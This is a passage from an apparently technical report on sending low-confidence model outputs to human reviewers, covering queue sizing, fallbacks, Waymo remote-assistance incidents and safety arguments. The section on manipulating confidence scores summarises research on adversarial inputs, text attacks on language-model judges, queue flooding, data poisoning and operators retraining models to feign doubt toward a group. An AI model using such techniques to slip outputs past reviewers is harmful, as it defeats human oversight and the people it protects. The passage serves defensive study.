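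Dividing cases between a model and people also requires them to make different mistakes. Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC with five commercial systems that look for signs of tuberculosis on chest X-rays. It reduced false alarms for three of them. For the other two, they showed that no rule for referring cases could have produced a significant improvement. A hospital can run the same analysis on its own past cases before changing how its doctors work.

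## Planning for late, missing or wrong answers

Some answers will be late, missing or wrong, so the organisation has to decide beforehand what the system does in each case. The screening studies could assume that every referred case would get an answer, because a mammogram can wait a day for a radiologist, but a driverless car in traffic may have only seconds to get help from a person.

### Choosing a fallback

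A fallback needs a time limit, a default action and a test of whether that action is safe where the system will take it.

The time limit depends on when waiting starts to do harm. Suppose a car travelling at 50 km/h detects an object on the road 100 metres ahead and sends a request to confirm that the object is safe to drive over. Braking gently, at 3 m/s², the car needs 32 metres to stop. It can drive on for 68 metres, or about five seconds, before it has to brake. Once it has stopped, the limit becomes how long it can stand in the lane before it obstructs other people. A bank that is unsure about a transfer may have until the evening. The limit has to cover the whole time from the request to the action, including the wait for a free reviewer.

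The same default action can be safe in one place and harmful in another. For example, a car that stops in a junction instead of at the kerb can block an ambulance as well as inconvenience its passenger. Engineers use the term "minimal risk condition" for the state in which an automated vehicle may end a trip it can't complete. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith wants the industry standard to set a minimum for what counts as such a state. He says a system arguably belongs in a lower class of automation, one that relies on a person to take over, if it pauses in an active lane where a human driver would not.

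Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, has a more demanding default. If nobody answers a truck's request, the truck should carry out a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information*). That works only if there is somewhere to pull off, so engineers have to test it on the actual route.

Tests of the fallback need to cover a whole fleet as well as single vehicles, because cars that all take the fallback at once may fill the available kerb space or block each other. The tests also need to reproduce whatever prevented the answer from arriving, since a fallback that needs a mobile connection, for example, won't work when the network has failed.

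### The arithmetic of a queue

In the running example, a threshold of 0.95 sends 1,500 cases a day to reviewers. Suppose they have room for 1,600. The simplest queueing formula assumes that cases arrive at random, that review times vary, and that the team works like one very fast reviewer with a single queue. If λ is the average number of arrivals a day and μ the capacity, then

average number of cases in the system = λ / (μ − λ)

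Dividing daily arrivals by spare daily capacity gives 1,500/100, or 15 cases waiting or under review. With 1,580 arrivals it gives 1,580/20, or 79. About 5% more work makes the queue about five times as long, because the spare capacity that clears the backlog after a busy hour falls from 100 cases a day to 20. If the team works around the clock, the average time from referral to answer rises from 14 minutes to 72.

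The share of late answers matters more than the average time. Under the same assumptions, the probability that a case takes longer than time t is exp(−(μ − λ)t). With a one-hour limit, 1.6% of answers are late at 1,500 arrivals a day and 43% at 1,580, so the number of cases that end in the fallback rises from about 23 a day to about 690.

Late answers also affect which cases are worth referring. With the earlier figures (C = 4 for a review, E = 100 for an error and a reviewer error rate e of 5%), the limit for referral was an error probability of 9%. If a share d of the answers is late and each fallback costs F, the average cost of a referral becomes

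C + (1 − d)eE + dF

Suppose holding a payment overnight costs 30. If 1.6% of answers are late, a referral costs 9.4 on average, and the threshold for referring a case hardly changes. If 43% are late, a referral costs about 20, so it is cheaper to accept cases with an error probability below 20%. The threshold may therefore need to be higher on busy days.

If cases arrive faster than the team can handle them, the queue keeps growing and has no stable average. For example, if an unfamiliar event doubles referrals from 1,500 to 3,000 a day, a team that can handle 1,600 falls behind by 1,400 cases a day. After one such day, a new case waits about 21 hours. When referrals return to 1,500, the team can clear only 100 old cases a day and needs two weeks to catch up. A team that could handle 2,000 a day would have a backlog of 1,000 after the same surge and clear it in two days.

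### Why doubts arrive together

The formula assumes that one doubtful case doesn't make another more likely. In practice the same model handles every case, so an input that confuses it once will confuse it whenever it appears. A large supplier changes the layout of its invoices, or fog settles over a city, and thousands of scores fall below the threshold within hours. The event can also reduce the number of reviewers or give them other work. (An attacker can flood a queue on purpose, which the next section covers.)

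Setting priorities shortens the wait for urgent cases. If 400 of the 3,000 referrals are urgent and reviewers always take those first, the urgent cases use only a quarter of the review capacity and seldom wait long. The backlog then consists of cases that can tolerate a delay. The order has to depend on the harm a delay would cause rather than on the confidence score, since a car in a junction needs an answer before an equally uncertain car at the kerb.

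An operator can have spare reviewers without leaving them idle by training staff with other duties to step in when the queue grows. It can also take on less work. In a letter to Senator Edward Markey, who investigated remote assistance in 2026, the robotaxi company Zoox said it monitors the workload of its remote staff and can call in more of them, move requests to another centre or reduce the number of cars available to passengers.

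When many referrals have the same cause, one answer may settle most of them. Suppose 1,450 of the 1,500 extra cases are invoices with the new layout, and a clerk finds that the model has been reading the delivery date as the payment date. Software can correct them all, leaving 1,550 cases, which the team can handle. A mistaken correction would affect all 1,450 invoices, so a clerk can first check a random sample of the corrected ones. If 32 out of 32 are right, the organisation can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 9%, the usual limit for referral.

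The organisation can also let the system proceed without an answer under conditions the organisation has set in advance. Narrow conditions that don't depend on the score are safer than a lower threshold for every case, though lowering the threshold would be simpler. The scores are least trustworthy when the inputs are unfamiliar, as Ovadia and colleagues found with distorted photographs. A bank, for example, might release small transfers to accounts the customer has paid before and hold the rest.

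### Waymo's remote assistance

Alphabet's Waymo has the best-documented queue of this kind among robotaxi services. When a car meets an ambiguous situation, it sends a question to a pool of remote agents. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one agent for every 43. Each agent answers one request and returns to the pool. Agents don't steer the cars or watch particular ones.

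The car stays in control while it waits, and it can reject the advice. Waymo also told Markey in its letter that the car resolves the vast majority of its questions before an agent answers. If the connection fails, the car is supposed to find a safe place to pull over. About half of the agents work in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan. Only a team in the United States handles collisions and other complex events.

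Waymo says a signal takes a median of 150 milliseconds to travel one way between a car and an agent at its American centres, and 250 milliseconds for centres abroad. The average time from a request to an answer, including the agent's thinking, is "a matter of seconds".

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report on seven companies by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, criticises the arrangement. None of the companies would disclose how often its vehicles request help. Waymo was the only one with agents overseas, who need a local driving licence rather than an American one. The report treats the extra 100 milliseconds of delay as a safety risk. It cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established a comparable figure for remote advice.

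The criticism of the secrecy is stronger than the criticism of the latency. A delay of a tenth of a second matters to someone steering a car remotely, but it adds little to an answer that takes several seconds. The wait for a free agent can be far longer, and an average doesn't show how long it gets in the worst hour of the year. To judge the risk, outsiders would need to know how many requests there are and what share of answers arrive late when demand is high.

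### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes request confirmation from an agent that they can go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The outage also caused a spike in these requests, and the resulting backlog added to the congestion.

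Waymo (2026) gave a fuller account in a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission. Some traffic signals were dark by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests to agents rose well above their usual level and answers slowed. Some cars waited at dark intersections until an agent replied. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reported more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that figure counts stops, and one car could stop several times. After more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. In the other cases, at least 63 according to SFCTA, people had to retrieve the car. Waymo points out that some stops had other causes, such as traffic.

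The waiting cars also held up emergency services and public transport. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes an ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late after a Waymo car blocked its way, and a fire unit that could not get past another. A third car delayed a public transport vehicle by 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one member of staff spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. The power cut had therefore overloaded the hotline for removing stopped cars as well as the agents who could have got them moving.

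Reports to the city peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended the service. Cars that have stopped taking passengers still have to cross dark junctions to reach a depot, so an operator has to act on the first signs of a surge, before the queue is long.

Observers disagree about the cause. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that it looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions* attributes the stoppages to the loss of mobile service, but also reports Waymo's statement that the system was overwhelmed. A lost connection may have contributed, but in its filing Waymo blames the volume of requests.

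Whether 70 agents were too few is less clear. Even if the cars had crossed all 7,000 dark signals between noon and the suspension, they would have averaged only about 20 crossings a minute. If each crossing had taken a full minute of an agent's time, 20 agents could have kept up on average. But the requests came in a spike, and the same agents also served Waymo's other cities. The way software assigned the requests could also have made the delays worse. Soon after the event, Smith suggested that companies in this industry often lack good systems for sorting and assigning requests when staff can't handle them all. He also noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis, so agents may have needed to free particular cars first.

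Waymo has since set up an internal alert for sudden rises in questions about dark signals. Staff can also mark a whole region as blacked out, so that one human judgement replaces hundreds of separate confirmations. A Waymo director told Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, that cars in such a region "don't even need to reach out" to an agent at each dark light. SFCTA reports that Waymo has also created a system for prioritising operational problems, but that the company would not say when it would have more capacity.

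These changes suit power cuts better than other emergencies. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) quotes Koopman as saying that regulators should demand proof that the cars would cope with an earthquake. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, wants backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. Waymo, by contrast, told the commission in its filing that the event raised no safety or reliability issue for the commission's new rules to address.

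On 4 July 2026, with more than 100,000 visitors in San Francisco for fireworks, Waymo cars were again part of gridlock. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown fed holiday traffic chaos* (2026) says that Mayor Daniel Lurie, citing reports, wrote that the manual overrides that let emergency crews move the cars "did not work as designed". He asked the state for a working override and proof that fleets can handle large incidents. Waymo replied that it had successfully supported some of the city's biggest events. Marking a region as blacked out doesn't help when the streets are full of people and the lights work.

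### A wrong answer in Austin

The answers in San Francisco came late, but in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026, an agent answered in time and gave the wrong answer. The account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) is preliminary, and the agency, which investigates transport accidents, may still change it.

A school bus stopped to pick up pupils, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. Texas law requires drivers to stop for such a bus. An empty Waymo car coming from the other direction was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

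The car's default was right, and the check replaced it with a mistake. Waymo stresses that its cars can reject advice, which helps when the advice conflicts with something the car can perceive, such as a cyclist in a suggested path. It helps much less when the car requests help with a fact it can't determine itself, because the car has little basis for rejecting the reply. Markey's report cites the incident as a reason to doubt the industry's assurance that cars ignore dangerous advice.

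The report also includes questions about whether the agent had an American licence and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated information. The agent was in Michigan, according to the NTSB, so Waymo's use of overseas staff does not explain this error. A delay of a fraction of a second is also an unlikely cause, because the signals were still active when the car moved off.

One possible weakness is that the question combines two questions. An agent would answer "No" whether they thought the vehicle was not a school bus or saw a school bus but missed the lights. Asking separately what the vehicle is and whether its stop arms are out would make such a mistake easier to detect.

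The car could also combine the agent's answer with its own estimate. Suppose, with invented figures, that the car puts the probability that the signals are active at 95% and that agents answer such questions wrongly 2% of the time. Before the answer, the odds that the signals are active are 19 to 1. A "No" is 49 times as likely if they are inactive (0.98/0.02), so the odds fall to 19 to 49, a probability of 28%, which is still far too high for the car to drive past children. A second, independent "No" would lower the probability to below 1%, but two people looking at the same poor image could easily make the same mistake.

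An operator might require two answers before the car moves but only one to keep it still, because waiting behind a bus does little harm and passing it could kill a child. Getting a second answer takes more of the agents' time, so the operator would need to limit the rule to a few dangerous situations to avoid lengthening the queue.

In CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, Waymo's safety chief said that the cars safely handle thousands of encounters with school buses a week, that none of the incidents had caused a collision, and that the cars do better than human drivers. He noted that human drivers in Austin had improperly passed school buses more than 10,000 times a year. These figures can't show which is safer without the number of encounters for both the cars and human drivers.

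The matter was still open in November 2026. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration had begun to review whether a software fix from late 2025 was adequate. Most of the incidents the agency had identified came after Waymo said the fix was complete. The review covers 2,895 vehicles and will also look for the causes of these later incidents. It is not a finding of fault. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) adds that Waymo says it has had no citations since March. The NTSB expected its own inquiry to take 12 to 14 months, so its conclusions may not appear before 2027.

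### A correct answer that did not reach the people who acted

On 20 October 2025, a camera system made by Omnilert mistook a student's bag of crisps for a gun outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. The procedure for doubtful alerts was sensible. According to The Banner, trained safety staff look at the image and either cancel the alert or validate it and notify the police.

According to the timeline from Baltimore County Public Schools (2025), the system issued the alert at 7:04 p.m., and three safety officials had reviewed and cancelled it by 7:06. But the system also sends alerts and cancellations to other staff "for awareness". At 7:17 the principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct because it was after school hours. Officers arrived at 7:23, 17 minutes after the cancellation, and handcuffed the student at gunpoint, as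 Stevens reports.

According to Particle.news' *Bodycam Shows Teen Handcuffed After AI Flags Doritos Bag as Gun*, which summarises other outlets' reporting, district officials said the principal had not seen the cancellation. Omnilert said its system had worked as designed. The detection and review may have, but the design also let an unconfirmed alert reach someone who could set off a police response without the reviewers' involvement.

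Two researchers writing in Salon use the Baltimore case to argue that a model's uncertainty gets lost once officials turn its output into a decision to send police. In this case the answer was lost as well, because people had already resolved the uncertainty and the officers still acted on the original alert. Neither a better threshold nor a more accurate reviewer would have prevented this.

The school system responded by promising to retrain its staff, which relies on people remembering the procedure when they are frightened. Software could instead replace the alert with its cancellation on every screen and require the reviewers' decision before anyone passes a report to the police. It could also withhold alerts from other staff until somebody has reviewed them, but the wait would need a short time limit because there could be a gunman outside the school. If no reviewer answered within a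 minute or two, the principal would receive the alert, clearly marked as unreviewed.

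## Protecting the confidence score from manipulation

When a confidence score determines which results get checked, someone may gain by manipulating it. A fraudster wants a payment wrongly classified as genuine to score above the threshold so that no reviewer sees it. Someone who wants to disrupt the service can push correct results below the threshold until the reviewers can't keep up. The organisation running the model can also artificially lower the confidence scores for people it would like to refuse or delay.

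### Raising confidence in wrong results

Adversarial examples are inputs that someone has altered slightly to make a model give a wrong answer. An attack on the confidence score can use smaller alterations because it only has to change the confidence, not the answer. In *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, Galil and El-Yaniv (2021) altered photographs so that networks became more confident where they were wrong and less confident where they were right. After the alterations, the EfficientNet network was more confident that a pair of binoculars was a tank than that a real tank was a tank.

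EfficientNet classified 77.67% of the ImageNet photographs correctly both before and after the attack. But nearly all of its 20% most confident answers were wrong after the researchers, who had full knowledge of the network, changed each colour value by up to 0.5% of its range. The area under the network's risk-coverage curve rose from 0.069 to 0.553. The researchers also simulated an attacker who sees only the network's answers and designs the alterations using ten other networks. This attack did less damage, raising the area to 0.185.

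The researchers also attacked SelectiveNet, a network that learns which inputs to reject. The attack raised its error rate on accepted CIFAR-10 images from 0.67% to about 8%.

In the running example, the worst attack of this kind would place all 407 errors among the 8,500 accepted results. The error rate among accepted results would rise from 0.69% to 4.8%, but overall accuracy would stay at 95.93%, so an organisation that monitored only accuracy would not notice the attack. Reviewers would receive 1,500 correct results and get 75 of them wrong. The daily cost would be 54,200, compared with 40,700 with no checks.

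To reverse the ranking, the attacker has to know which answers are right, which Galil and El-Yaniv acknowledge is a weakness of the attack. Some attackers don't need to find this out. Someone trying to bankrupt a lender could raise the model's confidence in every approval, and a fraudster already knows that their own payment is fraudulent.

Ledda, Angioni and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification*, tested an attack that raises a network's confidence whatever answer it gives. They mixed 600 photographs from CIFAR-10, which the networks had trained on, with 900 from CIFAR-100, which was unfamiliar to them, and altered only the unfamiliar photographs. As the alterations grew, the networks started to reject familiar photographs before unfamiliar ones.

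Deep ensembles resisted this attack worst, and Monte Carlo dropout tended to resist it best. Galil and El-Yaniv found ensembles more resilient than a single network. The two results are compatible because the first study compared ensembles mainly with dropout. The advantage Galil and El-Yaniv found was small under the strongest attack, which raised the area to 0.511 for an ensemble of ten and 0.555 for one network. An organisation that uses an ensemble because it ranks results well shouldn't rely on it to resist manipulation.

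### Attacks through text

*On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that attackers can manipulate the confidence a language model states, and that the attacker need not be the person using the model. An attack on a language model may require only the ability to submit text.

*JevBreak* (2026) measured how well a confidence threshold of 0.85 protects seven systems. On four of them, including two versions of the decision model Jev, most of the answers that attackers changed fell below the threshold and would have gone to a reviewer. Attackers could change only 0.3% to 4.9% of these systems' confident decisions without the new answer falling below the threshold. The share was about one in five on decider-4b and gpt-6-luna, and nearly nine in ten on GLiNER2.5. Half of the changed answers from GLiNER2.5 had a confidence of about 0.99 or more, so no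 practical threshold would have stopped them.

In *Same Attack, Different Judge* (2026), Jev flagged 79 requests as harmful, and the strongest attack made it pass 7 of them. Jev's confidence was low on all 7, so the threshold sent them to a reviewer. This small sample is compatible with a true catch rate as low as 65%, but the result agrees with those for Jev in *JevBreak*. A threshold can therefore catch manipulated answers if the attack also makes the model less confident, and an organisation has to test whether that happens with its own model.

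### Lowering confidence in correct results

Ledda and colleagues (2023) described the opposite attack, which makes a model appear unsure and creates unnecessary work for the people who check it, but they did not test it. *Calibration Attacks* (2024) tested attacks in both directions that left the models' answers unchanged. One version, which gave results random confidence scores, was less effective than the others but harder to notice because the scores looked more natural.

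An attacker may fill the queue by accident. In *JevBreak*, attacks that failed to change a confident decision still pushed the score below 0.85 in 66% to 91% of cases. *Same Attack, Different Judge* tried to fill the queue on purpose, by adding a sentence to harmless requests saying they might sound alarming but were legitimate. It reports that such an attack can work, but not against Jev.

Suppose that, in the running example, an attacker pushes 2,000 correct results below the threshold. Daily referrals rise from 1,500 to 3,500, and a team that can review only 1,600 falls behind by 1,900 cases a day. Even if the organisation found enough reviewers, they would get 100 of the extra cases wrong. Total errors would rise from 134 to 234 and the daily cost from 19,400 to 37,400. At the rates in *JevBreak*, the attacker would have to tamper with between 2,200 and 3,000 confident cases to push 2,000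 below the threshold.

An attacker could also combine the two methods. If the organisation accepts more doubtful results when its reviewers are busy, the attacker could flood them with referrals to lower the score that a fraudulent payment needs to pass.

Outsiders can also corrupt the training data before the model is in use. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work by Lorenz and colleagues, who showed that this can make many inputs trigger the fallback.

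When software chooses which of several checkers reviews a case, an attacker can target that choice too. *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (2025) shows that an attacker can alter a case so that it goes to a checker of the attacker's choosing. Making each checker harder to fool would not prevent this, because the case could still go to a checker that is sound but unsuited to it.

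### An operator that feigns doubt

A lender that openly refused a certain group would risk a discrimination case. Rabanser and colleagues show how it could instead lower its model's confidence for that group. It could then send those applicants through a slow review or keep asking them for more documents, and the regulator would see few refusals.

Here the operator alters the model, not the applications. The researchers retrained models to give low confidence for a chosen group while still giving the right answer. In a test on loan data, the group was people under 35 with a credit score below 600 who wanted a home improvement loan, about 2% of the cases. The retraining aimed for a confidence of about 0.6 in this group, although the model was right about 94% of the time. Overall accuracy was 91.7% before retraining and 91.8% after. An auditor who checked only accuracy, even within the group,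 would find nothing wrong.

### Evidence from the laboratory

The evidence for all these attacks comes from researchers' tests, not from incidents in working services. The image attacks required control of the digital file that the network received, and the most damaging ones also required full knowledge of the network. Image attacks would probably be harder to carry out on a vehicle that takes images from its own camera. The text attacks are more practical because many services accept text from strangers.

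An operator already has the access it needs to manipulate the confidence score by retraining its own model. The lack of known cases is weak evidence that this hasn't happened, because the manipulation is meant to look like caution.

### Training a model to resist

Adversarial training shows a network altered inputs during training and teaches it to give the right answer anyway. Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, argue that it also limits how far an attacker can move the confidence score. For two possible answers, let z be the true probability of one answer and β the amount by which an attacker can shift the model's output. In their idealised analysis, the trained model gives the answer a probability of

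α = z − β(2z − 1)

With z = 0.9 and β = 0.1, the output is 0.82. The model is underconfident before anyone attacks it, so an attacker has to raise the score further to make it overconfident.

They tested 23 networks with this training on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. After an attack that raised confidence, nine were overconfident on average. One CIFAR-10 network with 92% accuracy was underconfident by 32 percentage points without an attack, and attacks moved this gap to between 24 and 39 points. With a threshold of 0.95, the system would refer a large share of this network's correct answers. The organisation would therefore have to lower the threshold, which would remove much of the protection that comes from low scores.

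The training also gave only partial protection for photographs of unfamiliar but similar objects. Without an attack, six of the networks separated these from photographs of familiar objects with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.84. Under attack, five of them fell to between 0.64 and 0.68, and the sixth fell to 0.35, which is worse than chance.

Galil and El-Yaniv found that adversarial training gave no significant protection, but they tested only one network trained that way. The later study used networks from a public ranking of models whose answers are hard to change, which may explain the difference in results. Ledda and colleagues warn that their own ranking is only a guide, because other attacks might do more damage.

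### Checks that ignore the score

Manipulating the confidence score has no effect on checks that don't use it, such as the invoice rules and database lookups described earlier. A bank can also send every first payment above a certain amount to a reviewer, however confident the model is. A fraudster can't avoid this rule without giving up money.

A second neural network is less reliable for this purpose. Galil and El-Yaniv found that alterations designed on ten networks of one type also damaged the confidence scores of networks of four other types. An altered photograph may therefore mislead both networks.

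Random audits of accepted cases catch attacks that raise confidence in many wrong results. Under the worst attack on the running example, 100 accepted cases chosen at random would contain about five errors instead of fewer than one. The software has to choose them without using the score, and the auditor has to see the original input instead of the model's answer. (The next section deals with the size of such audits.)

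These audits are poor at catching rare fraud. If five fraudulent payments a day passed among 8,500 accepted results, checking 100 at random would find at least one on only about 6% of days. Rules aimed at costly cases are more useful against such fraud.

### Limiting referrals from one source

An organisation can protect the queue by limiting how many cases from one customer or account enter it each day. Suppose the limit is 10 and one account sends the 2,000 manipulated cases. Ten join the ordinary queue and the other 1,990 wait in a separate one, so they barely delay other customers' cases. The software must not accept the excess automatically, because an attacker could then send many doubtful cases to get some through unchecked.

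The limit fails if accounts are easy to create, since 200 accounts could send 10 cases each. It can also catch an honest supplier whose new invoice layout confuses the model. A reviewer should therefore check a few cases from the separate queue soon after it starts to grow.

### Proving calibration without revealing the model

None of these measures helps against a dishonest operator, who controls them all. An outside auditor could compare the model's confidence with its accuracy, but the operator may refuse to hand over the model and could invent the scores it reports. Rabanser and colleagues propose a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of showing that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. It works as follows:

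1. The auditor supplies reference cases with known answers.
2. The operator commits to one model in a way that prevents it from switching models later.
3. It proves that this model produced the score for each reference case.
4. It groups the scores into bands and proves whether the gap between confidence and accuracy in every band is below an agreed limit.

The auditor learns whether the model passed, but not how it works. Testing each confidence band matters because a small group hardly affects the average error. In the loan test, the manipulation raised this average, called the expected calibration error, from 0.009 to 0.029. The researchers mention 0.01 to 0.03 as a realistic tolerance for it, so the manipulated model could have passed. In the band that contained most of the group, the gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.11.

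The proof took 0.42 seconds per loan case on a laptop, or about an hour for 9,000 reference cases. The researchers estimated that it would take 333 seconds per image for a network that predicts age from photographs, or 18 days for their 4,741 reference images.

The audit can also miss manipulation if the reference cases include too few people from the affected group, and an auditor may not know which group to look for. A failed audit is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove dishonesty, since many models are badly calibrated by accident.

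A regulator with access to the case records can compare a group's confidence scores with its error rate. In the loan test, scores of about 0.6 implied that 40% of the group's results would be wrong, but only about 6% were. This comparison requires each applicant's true outcome, which may never exist for people who gave up during the review.

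## Showing that the procedure is safe enough and keeping it so

Once an organisation has chosen a threshold, a checker and a fallback, it has to show that they are safe enough together. Engineers do this with an assurance argument, also called a safety case. It starts from a claim, such as "at most 2% of cases end in an error", splits it into smaller claims, and gives the evidence and assumptions behind each one. The argument splits the main claim by confidence score, because the score determines whether a case depends on the model alone or on a reviewer or the fallback.

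### Dividing a tolerable rate of harm

The safety target depends on how much harm people will tolerate, so it can't come from the model's test results. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) proposes requiring the new system to be at least as safe overall as a person or a system without machine learning. It then uses a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of failures that lead to an accident, to work out how often each component may fail. Suppose an accident happens only if a classifier misses an obstacle and a separate emergency brake also fails, and the brake fails 1 time in 100. If people tolerate one accident per million obstacles, the classifier may miss at most 1 obstacle in 10,000, provided the two failures are independent.

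In the running example, the system accepts 85% of results, of which 0.69% are wrong, and refers the other 15% to a reviewer who errs on 5%. The share of all cases that end in an error is

0.85 × 0.69% + 0.15 × 5% ≈ 1.34%

or 134 cases a day. Suppose the organisation can tolerate 2%, or 200 a day, and divides them as follows.

| Source of harm | Budget per day | Expected per day | Upper bound (95% confidence) |
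|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong results above the threshold | 80 | 59 | 73 |
| Reviewer errors | 100 | 75 | 90 |
| Harmful fallbacks | 20 | 1 | depends on the day |

Each row needs its own evidence. The 73 comes from the upper bound of 0.86% on the error rate among accepted cases, calculated earlier from 59 errors in 8,500 test cases. The 90 is calculated by assuming that reviewers made 75 errors on 1,500 cases with known answers. If they had made 25 errors on only 500 such cases, the observed rate would still be 5%, but the bound would rise to 104 a day and exceed the budget.

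The evidence for the fallback row has to come from the busiest days, because an average is misleading. With 1,500 referrals and room for 1,600, about 23 cases a day get no answer in time. If holding a payment overnight does harm in one case in 20, that is about one harmful delay a day. With 1,580 referrals, about 690 cases wait too long and about 35 of them result in harm, well over the budget of 20.

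Each bound has a 5% chance of being too low, so the chance that at least one of three bounds is too low can be as high as 15%. Calculating each at 98.3% confidence limits this chance to about 5%. Counting errors treats them all as equally serious. If a few kinds of error do far more harm than the rest, they need a separate and much lower limit.

### What rare errors demand

Suppose the organisation wants to claim that at most 1 accepted result in 10,000 is wrong. If the true rate were exactly that, the chance of finding no errors in n independent cases would be (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, this chance has to fall to 5%:

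0.9999ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.9999 ≈ 30,000

One error in the sample raises the requirement to about 47,000 cases, and two errors raise it to about 63,000. Even a system with half the claimed error rate will probably fail the test. If its true error rate is 1 in 20,000, it has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 cases without an error.

The running example produces 30,000 accepted results in less than four days, but somebody would need 1,000 hours to establish the right answers, at two minutes a case. The example would also fail, because even the results with a score of 0.99 or more contain 14 errors in 7,000, or 20 in 10,000.

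Confident errors, which reviewers never see, therefore limit how safe the organisation can claim the procedure is. Raising the threshold to 0.9999 might remove them, but the organisation would have to test another 30,000 results above the new threshold before relying on that. The model's scores may be accurate around 0.99 but far too high at 0.9999, so they can't be the only evidence about its confident errors.

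A separate check can lower the limit. If a database lookup wrongly confirmed only 5% of the model's errors, as in an earlier example, running it on all 7,000 results in the top band would reduce the unnoticed errors from 14 a day to 0.7, or 1 in 10,000 results. But the organisation would have to show that the 5% also holds for confident errors. Since only 0.2% of results in the top band are wrong, finding 100 such errors to test the lookup on would take about 50,000 labelled cases from that band.

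### Bounds that depend on the conditions

A single error rate for all accepted cases can hide conditions in which the model does badly. Uncertainty wrappers, which Kläs and Sembach introduced in 2019, give each result a tested bound on the error rate under the conditions in which the model produced it.

Engineers first list conditions that could affect accuracy, such as rain, darkness or blur, and record them for every test case. A decision tree uses these conditions to sort the cases into groups with different error rates. The engineers then count the model's errors in each group on a second set of labelled cases and calculate an upper bound on the group's error rate. In use, software finds the group for each new case and attaches that group's bound to the result. The following figures are invented.

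| Condition | Test cases | Errors | Observed error rate | Upper bound (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp photograph | 10,000 | 20 | 0.2% | 0.29% |
| Blurred photograph | 1,000 | 30 | 3% | about 4% |
| Photograph taken at night | 50 | 0 | 0% | 5.8% |

The night photographs have the highest bound even though the model made no mistakes on them, because 50 cases are too few to rule out an error rate of several per cent. An overconfident network can't lower these bounds, since they come from counted errors and not from the network's own outputs. But every case in a group has the same bound, so a wrapper can't distinguish easy sharp photographs from hard ones. An organisation can use scores and bounds together, accepting a result only if its score is high and the bound for its conditions is low.

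A wrapper also estimates the probability that someone is using the system outside the conditions it was built for. If this probability is o and the bound for the group is u, the combined figure is 1 − (1 − u)(1 − o), which treats every use outside those conditions as an error. With u = 0.29% and o = 1%, the combined figure is 1.29%, most of which comes from o rather than from the model's accuracy.

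Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, show with real images that an object detector can perform much worse in some conditions than it does overall. They ran a detector on 10,000 photographs of street scenes and counted how many of the people in them it found. It found 65% both overall and in clear daylight, 58% on rainy nights, and only 5 of 22 people in fog at dawn or dusk. They add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each count, so their estimate for fog at dawn or dusk is 6/24, or 25%.

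The 25% is very uncertain because it comes from only 22 people, some of whom may have been in the same photographs. It is still a good reason to collect more foggy images, or to keep the system out of fog until someone has. The overall figure would not have shown this possible problem, because those 22 people were among nearly 25,000.

In use, the software's estimate of whether it is foggy may be uncertain. The method then divides each observation between fog and clear weather according to their probabilities. If the probability of fog is 80%, a missed person counts as 0.8 of a failure in fog and 0.2 of a failure in clear weather. If the software often classifies clear days as foggy, these easier cases make the detector look better in fog than it is.

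### Combining test results with checks during operation

Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, add up several kinds of evidence in one calculation. Their example is a car's sign detector. It may miss a stop sign without giving a warning in at most 0.2% of cases, and they want 99.99% confidence in this. Let t be the upper bound on the miss rate from testing, o the probability of use outside the intended conditions, and d the share of misses that a check during operation detects. The rate of misses without a warning is then at most

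t(1 − o − d) + o

The researchers assume that the detector misses every sign outside the intended conditions, because nobody can test a representative sample of what might happen there. The table shows the highest allowable t as they take more into account.

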